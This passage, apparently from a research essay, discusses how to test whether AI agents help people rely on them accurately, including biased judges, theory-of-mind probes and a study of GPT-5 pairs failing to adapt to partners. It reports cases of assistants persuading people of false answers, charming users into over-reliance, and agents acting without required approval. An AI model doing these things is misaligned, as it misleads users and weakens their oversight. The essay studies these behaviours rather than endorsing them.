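An agent might persuade people to rely on it without helping them judge its work. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed questions with an assistant that sometimes argued for a false answer. The conversations averaged just over a minute. On the final trials, participants adopted the false answers 82% of the time, if anything slightly more often than the true ones.

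The partner test penalises charm as long as the agent makes enough mistakes. In the illustration, charm made people accept more of everything, which lost them points on the unusual tasks but saved them points on the routine ones. If the test had included only routine tasks, the charming agent would have scored as well as the candid one, because people started out too cautious and the flattery happened to offset this. Every partner test therefore needs some tasks that the agent often gets wrong, and these will become harder to find as agents improve.

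It is unclear how much charm matters in practice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither an assistant's warmth nor its use of context had a significant effect on trust, although experiments with robots and game partners have found effects of warmth. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of an agent's manner on trust. People read simulated week-long logs in which an agent sometimes keeps making suggestions after the user has told it to go ahead, or acts without the approval it needs, and they rate their trust in it at days 2, 4 and 7. The agent always gets the task right, so differences in trust between the logs would have to come from how it treats the user.

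Some of an agent's apparent charm may be real social skill. People in the survey counted empathy and easy conversation as part of social intelligence, and users may tell a pleasant agent more about what they need. This is a reason to report partner choice, but not to count it towards the score for calibrated reliance.

### Biased human judges

People are slow to revise their opinions, carry over expectations from other systems and may judge a machine more harshly when it breaks convention. A score based on how much they rely on a machine will include these biases.

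Random assignment removes part of the problem. If people are equally slow to learn about every agent, all the scores will be lower but their order should stay the same. A researcher could also first measure each person's habits by having them work with a scripted partner of known accuracy. Someone who checks that partner's work far too often will probably do the same with the agent, and the researcher can adjust for this. *MINDGAMES* similarly keeps a fixed set of reference agents so that new agents can play against the same opponents.

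The test should also include both novice and expert judges and report their results separately. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Novices may be unable to recognise an agent's mistakes, while experts can often tell a good answer from a bad one without knowing the agent's record. An agent that helps novices judge its work may have little to offer experts.

In a partner test, though, handling human bias is partly the agent's job. An agent could compensate for users' slowness to notice a decline by warning them more clearly after an update has made it worse at something. If two agents make the same errors but one leaves its users with a more accurate view of its competence, that agent has handled its users better. Correcting for every bias would remove some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

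### Is a good estimate just statistics?

The Bayesian benchmark is a short formula that works equally well for a colleague, a coin or a faulty printer, so a machine could match it perfectly without understanding anything about other agents.

ASIST, an earlier program by the US defence research agency DARPA to test artificial social intelligence, had a related problem. It studied AI advisers for human teams. Its test environments, described in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), were versions of the game Minecraft, including one in which teams carried out a search and rescue. The advisers were supposed to reason about what people knew and wanted. But according to *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they could do the tasks without such reasoning, and perhaps do them best that way. The paper recommends tasks that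 make reasoning about minds necessary, partly by giving the people involved different information.

The objection is correct for the basic judge test, which would show that a machine can learn from a partner's record but not that it understands partners. One way to test for understanding is to limit what the partner can see. Suppose a partner makes good suggestions for 20 rounds, and then a screen blocks its view of the launch. A machine that only counts successes would keep trusting the partner until several suggestions had failed. A machine that considers what the partner can see would expect a poor suggestion the first time the screen appears, before it has any record of how the partner performs with the screen in place. It should also trust the partner again as soon as the screen is gone.

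Another way is to make it unclear whether the partner can't do something or doesn't want to. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may be unable to lift it or may have a different plan. The paper's program considers many sets of abilities the partner might have, simulates how the team would do the job with each set, and favours the sets whose simulations match what happened. It can then use what it has learned in a different task with the same partner.

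The program worked less well with real people when it compared their behaviour with a single best plan. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 recordings from 15 people playing a cooperative cooking game and found that people often didn't follow that plan. Comparing their behaviour with a range of plausible plans substantially improved the program's estimates of what they could do.

This method is also statistical, so using statistics does not rule out social understanding. The important difference is between modelling a success rate and modelling an agent with abilities, goals and a point of view. Tisnikar and colleagues' program models only part of such an agent, because it assumes that both sides share a known goal. A machine could not pass the tests with the screen and with unclear motives simply by counting successes.

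### Success without adaptation

A machine can also succeed with its partners without learning anything about them. In Secret Mafia, one of the MINDGAMES games, the rankings partly reflected which agents coped with their opponents' errors, such as invalid moves.

A clearer example is a game in which partners describe abstract shapes. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of agents running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with recordings of 42 pairs of people. Both partners see a board with 20 pieces, and one describes a target piece for the other to find. The partners swap roles after each success, and the same shapes recur.

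The models succeeded in 95% of rounds and people in 99.8%. People became more efficient. They needed 3.9 turns per success over the first 20 rounds but 2.6 over the whole session, as they replaced long descriptions with short names such as "the batman". Late in the session, they used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start. The models took about two turns throughout, and their descriptions hardly became shorter. They averaged about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. They also failed more often in later rounds, when they had the most shared history to use.

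To test whether partners had adapted to each other, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by combining one speaker's words with those of a speaker from another pair who was describing the same shape at a similar stage. Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among the models, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs. The models used the same words because they described the shapes in the same way, whoever their partner was.

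This evidence has limits. Overlap was already at 98%, so real pairs could hardly have scored higher than artificial ones, although a separate measure of how much wording the agents reused also showed only a modest effect of shared history. The study tested one model, and its sessions were shorter than people's because they ended whenever an agent revealed the target's label. Each shape came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, but people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention. The agents also lost no points for long messages, so they had no reason to be brief. Extra words may do little harm between two machines, but a human partner would have to read them all.

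Both tests of competence could use the same kind of control. In a partner test, the researcher can record how many checks, words and minutes people need for each correct result. A candid agent should need to give fewer warnings as a user learns where it tends to fail. If it repeats the same long warning before every task, people might rely on it correctly in every round even though the agent has learned nothing about them.

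In a judge test, the researcher can replace the partner halfway through with a stranger of equal ability and tell the machine about the change. A machine that had learned about the old partner should return to roughly its starting level of reliance, apart from any change due to its own improvement at the task. If it treats the stranger as it treated the old partner, it may have become more trusting in general without forming a view of either one.
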